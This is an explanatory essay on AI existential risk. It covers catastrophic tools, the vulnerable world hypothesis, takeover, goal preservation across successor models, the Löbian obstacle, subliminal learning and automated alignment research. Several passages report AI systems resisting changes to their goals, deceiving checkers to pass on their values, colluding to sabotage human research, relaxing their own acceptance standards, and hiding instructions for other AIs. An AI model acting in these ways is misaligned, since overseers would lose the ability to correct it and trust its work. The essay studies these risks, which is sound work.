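AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024) belongs to a research group's catalogue of reasons to think that AI poses an existential risk, or "x-risk". The argument is short:

1. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them.
2. AI will greatly speed up the development of such technologies.
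3. AI will also give many more people access to them.
4. So AI development poses an existential risk.

AI Impacts gives four reasons why AI would increase the dangers from new technologies. People might face these dangers sooner. AI might lead to a technology that lets small groups cause enormous destruction and leaves everyone else without a defence. It might make unpopular projects easier. And a catastrophic accident becomes more likely as the number of powerful technologies grows.

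Perhaps the least obvious risk is that AI could make unpopular projects easier to carry out. A plan to kill millions of people has always needed many scientists and workers, most of whom would refuse to help or would report it. If AI did most of the work, a handful of people might be enough.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, worries that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give groups that want to end the world the competence they lack. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people and harmed thousands, but achieved far less than they wanted.

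Developers train AI systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts that the refusals will hold. The knowledge needed to cure diseases overlaps with the knowledge needed to cause them, so a model that understands biology deeply will be useful for both. Armies and some open-source groups will want models without restrictions. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining a downloadable model to give much more help with biological weapons cost only a few hundred dollars.

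Most of the objections are about how large the danger is. AI Impacts notes that AI should speed up protective work too, that many technologies speed up the development of others, and that the point about unpopular projects describes an effect but not its size. Another of its posts, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, adds that people may develop a catastrophic technology and never use it, and that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

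The history of nuclear weapons offers some support to both sides. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and only nine states have them. But Nielsen points out in *Which Future?* (2026) that at least twice, a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The first premise depends on which technologies are possible. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. People can't put a ball back, and so far they have not drawn a black one.

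Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

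A technology could do this in four ways:

- **Easy destruction.** Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction.
- **A reason to strike.** Powerful states gain from using a devastating weapon first, perhaps because they fear that a rival will.
- **Many small harms.** Millions of people have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the total is disastrous, as in a much worse version of global warming.
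- **Hidden danger.** People use a technology in good faith and discover too late what it does.

To illustrate how an invention could make destruction easy, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people today.

Persuading half of the people willing to attack to change their minds would help little, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 prevents disaster only if the technology requires between 4,000 and 8,000 of them, which has about a 7.5% chance. Bostrom likewise estimates that halving the number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

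Bostrom concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing, including constant surveillance of everyone, and strong global governance. If monitoring cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Bostrom also describes how such a system could entrench a tyranny, and does not say whether it would be worth that danger. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

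In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look random. Engineers can often work out what is possible long before anyone builds it, so Ćirković wants researchers to map future technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. The aim is to prevent dangerous inventions instead of watching everyone in case they use one.

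This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who suggests that some technologies might show signs of danger before they are invented, and recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. A map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone looking for a weapon. In Bostrom's story of a bomb that is easy to make, the physicist who discovers how to make it can't explain to colleagues why they should stop their research without revealing the discovery.

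Ćirković also objects that surveillance might create more of the people it is meant to catch, because totalitarian rule radicalises its victims. This is plausible, but the main illustration is a character in a novel who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also describes a rival Friendly World Hypothesis, which says it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. One possible argument for it is that the Earth has survived for billions of years, so anything that could easily destroy it should have happened by chance already. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas a person or machine that understands chemistry can search for the dangerous ones.

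To show how a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and no oxygen in its air. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they knew enough chemistry, one of them could easily start one that spread across the planet.

Nobody knows whether the real world has anything comparable, and assuming that it does is the weakest step in the case for extinction through AI-assisted weapons. This assumption is hard to support, because the surest way to prove that a black ball exists would be to find one. Smaller disasters don't require a black ball, since a weapon could kill a great many people without threatening civilisation.

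### Power through technology that others lack

An AI system could also use an invention for its own purposes. This would lead to catastrophe only if the system had aims that conflict with people's, invented something that gave it a decisive advantage, got it built before anyone intervened, and had a reason to use it against people.

History provides the best evidence that inventions can lead to catastrophe. Bostrom observes that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, European inventions for crossing oceans and projecting force were in effect a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, although these peoples had not invented it themselves. Nielsen treats an AI takeover as a special case of dangerous invention, in which the AI itself is the invention people should not have made. On this view, making an AI obey its user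 would prevent a takeover by the AI but would not stop a user who wanted a weapon.

The history of colonies also gives some reason for doubt. AI Impacts points out that powerful countries have usually controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent. This is stronger evidence against extinction than against a long loss of control. Colonial powers also often needed the labour of the people they ruled, while an AI with capable machines might not need human labour.

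The claim that one system would get so far ahead is the hardest part to defend. Bostrom's takeover scenario includes a period of secret preparation, but a factory or laboratory needs materials, electricity and usually people, any of which could reveal the plan. Other companies and governments would also have capable AI systems. A secret invention is therefore more plausible if it is small and quick to make, or exists only as software.

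### Products that fail in ways nobody understood

Inventions can cause harm that nobody intended. Nielsen notes that the inventors of asbestos products, leaded petrol and CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer) meant to help people. Expert designers can also misjudge their own work. In 1954 an American nuclear test released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million or so, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in an earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

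*Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) considers what could go wrong if AI designed machines and devices with little human involvement. It leaves existential risk aside and describes its analysis as theoretical.

One danger is that people check an AI's designs less carefully as it improves, so more errors get through even though it makes fewer. Suppose an early system makes 100 serious errors in a thousand designs and engineers catch 95 of them, so five reach customers. A later system makes only 20 in the same number of designs, but the engineers have come to trust it and catch only half, so ten reach customers.

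Russell's King Midas problem, in which an incomplete request leads to harm, can affect ordinary products too. Göpfert and colleagues give the example of a rain jacket. An AI that considered only how well the jacket kept water out might coat it with toxic chemicals that never break down. Human engineers would usually avoid such chemicals without being told.

Some of the risks come from replacing human engineers, who can refuse to work on something unethical or tell the public about it. Human designers have biases too, but those of a widely used AI system would appear in many companies' products at once.

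The paper proposes several safeguards:

- People control the overall process and are accountable for the results.
- Those people understand each design well enough to judge whether it is safe.
- They also test it thoroughly, because their understanding may be wrong.
- They define the task narrowly and separate the systems that set it, carry it out and check the result. Otherwise a system could make a bad design acceptable by loosening the requirements.
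- The AI asks for clarification when it is unsure what people want, and people assess the design in its wider setting.

Göpfert and colleagues suggest being suspicious of any feature that doesn't help a product do its job, because it might have a second, harmful purpose. They also want developers to prevent one AI from passing hidden instructions to another through the name of a component or an engraving in a computer model.

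Requiring that people understand a design is the most demanding of these safeguards, because the designs they cannot understand may include the ones they would most want. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) includes the counterargument that people already develop some technologies, such as drugs, largely by trial and error, without knowing much about how they work. Trial and error works tolerably well when a failure shows up quickly and affects few people, but it works badly for something like CFCs, which were already in use around the world when scientists discovered the harm.

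Most faulty products would injure their users or fail to work. To cause a global catastrophe, a faulty product would have to be in use nearly everywhere, or start an irreversible process, before anyone noticed the fault. The claim that this could happen is the weakest step in the argument, though it is more plausible if many products share a design from the same AI.

### How much would people still understand?

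How far people could apply these safeguards depends on the kind of AI. Conitzer distinguishes three possible futures, in which recursive self-improvement reaches different levels. People deciding whether to use an AI's invention would be in a different position in each.

At the first level, AI stays mostly digital. It might design a new engine, but people, or laboratories they run, would have to build it. People would naturally have a chance to study the design first, as long as nobody had hacked the equipment. Conitzer therefore suggests improving computer security at this level, including in automated laboratories.

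At the second level, AI runs factories but people can still follow its reasoning. An engineer with enough time could understand any one of its machines, but a factory might produce new designs faster than engineers could study them, and it would need their approval only if someone had built in that requirement. People might have to check a sample of the designs and rely on other AI systems to check the rest.

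At the third level, where people cannot grasp the AI's concepts, even an honest explanation would not help. Conitzer compares this to the film *Contact*, in which people build a device from alien plans without understanding the science. People could still test such a device, but only for the dangers they had thought of. Predicting what something does is also different from knowing what it makes possible. Conitzer imagines aliens who can predict the result of every experiment in ordinary mechanics, yet could never have thought of the wheel.

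People might approve inventions they did not understand at any of these levels. Conitzer doubts that judges would often overrule a program that labels a defendant high-risk, and expects people to find it even harder to reject a superhuman AI's advice.

Conitzer does not say which level is most likely, and is not sure that anyone has thought about it enough. As Conitzer points out, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* seems to predict something milder than the third level, and perhaps milder than the second. It argues that greater intelligence would not remove the need to wait decades to see a drug's long-term effects, and that such delays would still set the pace of change for most people.

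### Factories that need no people

AI systems currently depend on people to make chips, supply electricity and repair machines, which gives people some power over them. An AI that killed or alienated everyone would stop working once its hardware wore out, so even an AI with harmful aims would have a reason to keep people alive and cooperative. That reason would disappear if robots could do all the work needed to keep AI systems running.

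This could lead to catastrophe only if AI were able to maintain an entire industrial system, people let it do so or failed to stop it, and its aims left people too little room to pursue their own.

The change might be gradual and peaceful. A company automates a mine because robots are cheaper, and another company automates the power station that supplies it. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it. After enough of these decisions, people might no longer remember how to run the system by hand, and switching it off would cut off their own food and electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar process, in which people hand over important decisions, then lose real influence, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it.

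They stress that people can hand over work without losing control. People could keep the right to make final decisions, other suppliers, and institutions able to reverse the arrangement. Anyone arguing that control would be lost has to explain why all of these safeguards would fail permanently.

The argument also has to explain how machines could replace the whole supply chain. A chip factory relies on thousands of specialised materials and parts, and each supplier has suppliers of its own. Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines left out fuel and repair, but a real system would need both. If 99% of the industry ran without people, the other 1% could still bring it to a halt, much as a few unautomated tasks can hold back AI research. Complete independence from people would therefore probably take years and be visible to everyone. People would have time to object, although they may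 not want to if the factories are making them rich.

### When does AI help defence more than attack?

AI could also help prevent many of these disasters, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do or by testing products more thoroughly. Much depends on whether defences would improve as fast as threats appeared.

Suppose ten dangerous inventions arrive at even intervals over a century, and each takes five years to defend against. At most one is undefended at any time. If AI causes all ten to arrive within a decade and defences still take five years, up to five are undefended at once, and the same scientists and officials may have to deal with all of them. But if AI also cuts the time for each defence to six months, then again at most one is undefended at a time, and the total time people are exposed falls by 90%. So if AI sped up threats and defences equally, people could end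 up safer.

Nielsen doubts that defences will keep pace with threats. AI might discover threats at the speed of its computers, whereas many defences need governments and whole societies to act together. Nielsen also argues that markets tend to provide too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it. One possible remedy is to tax AI companies for the harm their models cause.

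Fire shows that defence can work even when attack is much easier. Anyone can start a fire with a match, but people have reduced the danger through building codes, better materials, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches that can't burn houses. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. Nielsen suggests that societies might make buildings safer from disease in a similar way. But societies developed fire safety over a long time, and no single fire could destroy every city while they were learning.

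AI should help defenders more than attackers when an attack depends on something scarce that governments can guard, such as the material for nuclear bombs, or when a single solution can protect everyone. Software flaws often have such a solution, because a developer can send the same fix to millions of computers, although their owners still have to install it. Monitoring for disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes also helps defenders much more than attackers.

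AI should help attackers more than defenders when the ingredients are common, protection has to be in place everywhere, or one success is enough. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If AI lets them make 1,000 attempts and lets defenders halve the success rate of each, the chance rises to more than 99%. Bostrom accepts that developing protective technologies first is not a complete answer to such dangers. It can buy time, but it can't solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances.

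People may still respond in time, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical reply, and expects dealing with problems as they arise to work well in the short term. But a sudden advance can surprise even experts. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was one of the most senior American officers in the Second World War, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

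The hope of better defences is also a reason not to delay AI for too long. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes "state risks", which build up for as long as people remain vulnerable, from "step risks", which come from a single event, such as the creation of superintelligence. A superintelligence that shared human aims could reduce state risks such as asteroids and war, so delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer.

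McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 of a percentage point of existential risk a year, so if they were the only other danger, waiting to build a superintelligence would be much safer. Waiting has less of an advantage if people are likely to invent new weapons in the meantime. But these figures are rough guesses, and the other dangers are a reason not to wait only if the superintelligence would use its inventions to protect people.

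## Would a successor keep the aims of the system that built it?

Even if people could trust one AI system, they might not be able to trust the one it builds. Every new generation would have to meet Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to stay under control.

A successor can keep the aims of the AI system that built it without pursuing the aims of the people in charge. Passing on aims faithfully helps people only if the builder had the right aims. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to build a better AI for managing its patients, and the builder cares only about short waiting lists because its training rewarded them. If the successor has exactly the same aim, patients may suffer, since a hospital can shorten its list by turning sick people away.

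*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a problem shared by a person who builds an AI, an agent that relies on its future self and an AI that builds a more intelligent successor. All three have to trust something else with their aims. Kings have the same problem with their heirs, as do founders whose organisations later drift from their purpose.

### Why an AI would protect its aims

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, that a rational agent would try to keep its goals unchanged. An agent judges possible futures by its current goals, so it would see a future in which it stopped pursuing them as a loss. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, it would destroy its own collection, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

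Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to preserve its goals "goal-content integrity" and argues that it can matter more to the agent than survival. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has no reason to resist being replaced by a faster AI with the same goal. By the same reasoning, it has a motive to control the goals of any successor it builds. The argument requires only that the AI act as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it have feelings.

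Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goals to win the trust of others. The argument also assumes that the agent reasons well. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) points out that an earlier mathematical analysis, which supported Omohundro, assumed a perfect maximizer. An agent that makes mistakes may approve a change that looks harmless and drift from its original goals.

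It is less clear whether today's language models have goals stable enough to protect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this with a question in which a model imagines designing its successor and chooses between two options. It can make the successor follow the official specification, even though its own preferences may disappear. Or it can pass on its own values and deceive the people who check the result. The study's main conclusion is that the text about AI that models are trained on affects how aligned they are. However, a multiple-choice answer is only weak evidence of what a model would do with real access to a training run.

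Some people hope that a more intelligent AI would notice its own bad aims and correct them. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI may well want to change itself, but not necessarily in ways people would like. Some humans become kinder as they learn more, but a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined might just kill more effectively. Goal-content integrity further weakens the hope, because an AI would use its existing aims to judge whether to correct them.

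### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that wants its successor to share its aims has to work out whether the successor will. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that this is surprisingly hard even for an idealised agent that acts only on mathematical proof. They were studying "tiling" agents, which build successors like themselves, as one tile repeats across a floor.

The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Let φ be any statement, and let □φ mean "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

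if *T* proves (□φ → φ), then *T* proves φ.

The part in brackets means "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true". According to the theorem, *T* can prove this statement about φ only if it can already prove φ, even though the statement seems like something any sensible system should accept about its own proofs.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem for a false statement such as 0 = 1. A system that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" in effect proves that it contains no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, it then also proves that 0 = 1, so it does contain a contradiction.

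Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show what this does to an agent that wants to improve itself. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. It takes a different action only if it has a proof in *T* that the action is at least as good as the default. Call such an action acceptable. The agent now considers building a successor:

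1. The successor would be better at thinking of actions, but it would follow the same rule and use the same system *T*.
2. The agent cannot check all the successor's choices in advance. If it could, it would hardly need the successor.
3. So it tries to reason in general terms. The successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof in *T* that an action is acceptable, and therefore everything it does will be acceptable.
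4. This reasoning assumes that if *T* proves an action acceptable, the action really is acceptable. The agent must prove this in *T* for every possible action.
5. By Löb's theorem, *T* can do so only if it already proves that every possible action is acceptable, including blowing up the laboratory.

An agent that could prove all this would approve anything, so a sound agent cannot complete the fourth step. It therefore has to reject a successor that is exactly as careful as itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change helps, has the same problem.

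Fallenstein and Soares show that the obvious remedy, an extra axiom stating that the agent can trust successors that use its own system, makes the agent too trusting. An agent that wants to press a button, but does not care when, reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that a still later self will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. Every later self reasons the same way, and none ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

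### What later work has solved

One partial solution uses a series of formal systems, each of which can prove that the one below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts with the seventh system can build a successor that uses the sixth, and so on down, but after seven rewrites no systems are left. Starting with the thousandth allows more rewrites, but the series still runs out.

In 2013, Fallenstein found a better solution, which uses an endless series of systems. Each system can trust the next, but only for statements that something holds at every moment, where a computer can check any given moment. This includes "The AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*, for every *t*" but not "The AI will press the button eventually". An agent using this approach could justify any number of rewrites, though Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

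*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests avoiding much of the difficulty by having the first agent make the decisions and use the second only to prove theorems. This would give up much of the benefit of having a successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes another approach, showing that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offering two replacements that remain consistent.

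More recent work considers agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that is very confident in its successor, without having proof, might escape the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that, under certain assumptions, such an agent would never strictly prefer to modify itself and could trust its later choices without knowing what they will be.

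The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The agent must not be penalised merely for how it thinks, and in the most realistic version each modification can change only one of its future decisions. The agent must also estimate the value of a later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have thought of it. The proofs show that an agent may have no reason to modify itself, but not that it could trust a successor much more intelligent than itself.

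Current AI systems do not act on proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop them from building successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests each new version and keeps the ones that work. An AI can therefore build a better successor without being able to prove that the successor is better or safe. For this reason, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the obstacle as a limit on self-improvement rather than a barrier to it.

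Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents will not reason about the world by formal logic alone, but they expect similar problems to appear in other forms. An early system that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle ran into the procrastination paradox. They also expect an AI to want formal proof when it needs to be very sure about a successor's code. A neural network's code is easier to verify than its behaviour, which depends on billions of parameters, and nobody can yet write down the statement about its aims that the AI would need to prove.

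*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a system's true performance can fall while it improves on a substitute measure, even if its goals never change. For example, a series of successors could get better at passing honesty tests while becoming less honest in situations the tests did not cover.

### Would a cautious AI refuse to build a stronger one?

An AI might not build a successor if it cannot make sure that the successor will share its aims. The law professor Peter Salib makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024, first posted in 2023). He reasons that a more capable AI threatens the AI that creates it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

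An AI that trains its successor with the same reward it had itself may still produce a successor with different aims. Salib illustrates this with an AI that people train to make paper clips. During training, the AI gets rewards for bending metal into clips, and it learns to value the bending. It then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI sees it as a rival that wastes metal by casting it instead of bending it.

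Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system learns to pursue something that coincided with reward in training instead of what its designers intended. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest.

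An AI could not simply copy its real aims into a successor, because they are spread across its parameters in a form that nobody can read. Making an exact copy of itself might not be safe for the AI either. If it wants to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, the copy would want to maximise the amount that the copy bends, so the two would compete.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and making sure that an improved AI has the right aims. Salib expects them to arrive in that order because each is harder than the last. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If so, an AI able to improve itself would already recognise the danger and would wait. Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have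 their way". AI systems might even cooperate to sabotage human research into more powerful models.

As Salib acknowledges, the pause would give people time only until an AI learned to align successors with its own aims, which might not be good for people. He hopes that people and AI would be about equally capable during the pause, so people would have a fair chance of solving the alignment problem first.

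The argument is weaker for improvements that carry little risk of changing an AI's aims. For example, an AI might move to faster chips, or make temporary copies of itself and delete them when they finish a task. Salib replies that building better hardware would take many visible actions in the real world, and that running much faster could itself change what an AI prioritises. The hardware point is weaker when a company is already buying the chips.

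Caution about building successors might also restrain the wrong systems. If simple aims are easier to preserve than complicated ones, an AI that wanted only paper clips could be more confident about building a successor than an AI that cared about everything people value.

Even an AI that understood the danger might decide to take the risk. Suppose the metal-bending AI expects to bend a million tonnes if it builds no successor. A successor that shared its aim would bend ten million, and one that didn't would bend none. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance that it shares the aim is above 10%. The threshold is even lower if the AI expects people to replace it soon, because it would then bend less metal by itself.

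The most serious objection is that people, not AI systems, currently decide whether to build the next model. Many of them understand the risk and continue anyway, and a company could retrain a model that refused to help. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that it had not yet seen progress level off. Salib could answer that the argument excludes AI that people use as a tool for improving AI, and that today's models lack the stable aims it assumes. But then the argument is no reassurance about the systems doing the work now.

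### Traits that pass between models by accident

A model can also influence its successor without trying to. Companies often train one model on text that another has written, and in July 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that such text can carry traits that have nothing to do with its meaning. One of their experiments went like this:

1. They gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls.
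2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and removed any answer that contained something other than numbers.
3. They trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same original model, on these lists.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal. It chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before the training.

Misalignment, a more worrying trait, passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time. Students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

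Filtering failed because the signal was not in the meaning of the numbers. Two copies of a model respond to training in similar ways, so training the student to imitate the teacher's lists also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small step of training. The proof assumes that both models start with the same parameters, and in the experiments the effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

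Later in 2025, Schrodi and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that it depends on a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these places out of the training mostly removed the effect. Rewording the prompts also usually suppressed it.

A successor meets the condition of a shared starting point if a company makes it by improving an existing model with data that the model wrote. A successor trained from scratch generally doesn't, though it can still learn bad habits from text that openly displays them. Real training data is also much more varied than lists of numbers, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

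Subliminal learning shows that people cannot be sure a model's output is harmless to its successors just because they find nothing wrong with it. It is not goal-content integrity, since the teacher does nothing to protect its preferences. It also doesn't solve the AI's problem of passing on its aims, because the student picks up some traits and not a complete set of goals.

### Could rare faults compound?

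Today's models are occasionally misaligned. In its June 2026 article on AI that builds itself, Anthropic raised the concern that such cases could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

How serious this is depends on whether each generation has more or fewer faults than the last. Suppose a model does something seriously misaligned in one task out of 10,000. After ten generations, the rate would be about one in ten if it doubled each time, and about one in ten million if it halved.

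Developers try to lower the rate by testing each model and correcting the faults they find. But faults that the tests can't detect remain, so the measured rate could fall while the real one rose. AI systems may also come to run the tests themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a system able to revise its own method of improvement might relax the standards by which it accepts changes. Any guarantee about the old method would then need checking again.

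There is little direct evidence so far. The survey cites research by Sahoo and colleagues in which measures of alignment shifted over a limited series of updates. What happens over longer series is treated there as an open question. Subliminal learning is one way a fault could pass from one generation to the next, but this alone would not make the fault grow. In the main misalignment experiment, the student was misaligned less often than its teacher.

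Anthropic also describes a better outcome, in which models are aligned well enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have not. If they could not find any, they might even be wise enough to stop development. This is close to what Salib predicts, except that the models would stop for people's benefit as well as their own. The company admits that it may be unable to build tools that show which of these futures is happening.

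### Handing alignment research to AI

If AI research speeds up and alignment research does not, each new model will be harder to align in the time available. Many people at AI companies therefore want AI to do the alignment research too.

Anthropic reported an early test of this in April 2026. It gave a team of AI agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem stands in for the future task of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, tested them, shared their findings and tried again.

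The score measured how much of a gap they closed. At the bottom of the gap was the performance of the weak supervisor on its own. At the top was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. So

share of gap recovered = (result − bottom) ÷ (top − bottom).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. For example, if the weak supervisor got 60% of answers right and the top of the gap was 80%, the researchers would have reached about 65% and the agents about 79%.

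The agents worked far more hours than two people do in a week, so the result does not show that one agent is better than one researcher. But $18,000 for 800 hours is only $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily pay for much more of this work.

The problem suited them because people had already chosen it and created a way to score the answers. Many questions in alignment have no such score. If we could score whether a superintelligence had good aims, much of the alignment problem would already be solved.

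The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to the larger models Anthropic uses in its products. This is a serious limitation because a method for aligning successors has to work on a model more capable than the ones researchers developed it on.

Conitzer supports some use of AI in alignment research but thinks that automating it fully "seems a contradiction in terms". Suppose people build an AI to do all the remaining alignment research and then play no further part. Because that AI may or may not have the right aims, building it is itself alignment work, the last piece that people do. Conitzer doubts that they could do it well without a clearer idea of what might go wrong. In the past two years, leading models have shown several kinds of safety failure that Conitzer is not sure anyone clearly anticipated.

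Conitzer considers one possible exception. If the AI could simulate people perfectly, it could keep asking the simulated people what they wanted. Nobody can simulate people that well now, and an imperfect simulation would rely on the AI's own model of people, which is one of the things that might be wrong.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the last alignment work people must do may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, because they would need to align only an AI about as capable as themselves. That AI would then build a slightly more capable successor that it could still trust, perhaps using the same methods people had used to align it, and the successor would do the same. Such systems could do more alignment research in months than the whole field has done so far, and might think of things that people have missed.

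People would still have to get the first system right, so this doesn't refute Conitzer. It makes their task smaller but adds many handovers, each of which could fail. If every handover had an independent 99% chance of preserving the right aims, the chance of getting through 20 of them would be about 82%. At 95% each, it would be about 36%. The chances might improve if each system found better methods than the last, or get worse if methods that worked on one model failed on a more capable one, as the agents' method partly did in April.

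There is also a risk of circularity, since people would rely on an AI's research to judge whether they can rely on AI. This matters less if they can check the work. An AI with bad aims could hardly fake a proof that a computer can verify, but it might, without anyone noticing, bias its judgement about which risks deserve study. An honest AI could also make a mistake that its reviewers would share, since they are often copies of the same model.

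People could approve each important step instead of handing over everything. Conitzer worries that the process might become too fast or too complicated for them to follow, even if the AI tried to help. If companies are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, Conitzer would rather they had automated alignment research than nothing, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". Conitzer's impression is that even the people most enthusiastic about the idea do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

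## What rules and limits apply when AI builds AI?

AI companies are handing research to AI, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do when its models reach them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI that does AI research.

### Where the companies draw the line

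Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to cross its threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other concerns the pace of progress and has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
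2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or chips.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double the pace. Making researchers twice as productive would usually not be enough to double the pace, because progress also depends on chips. Anthropic clarified this in April after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was ambiguous.

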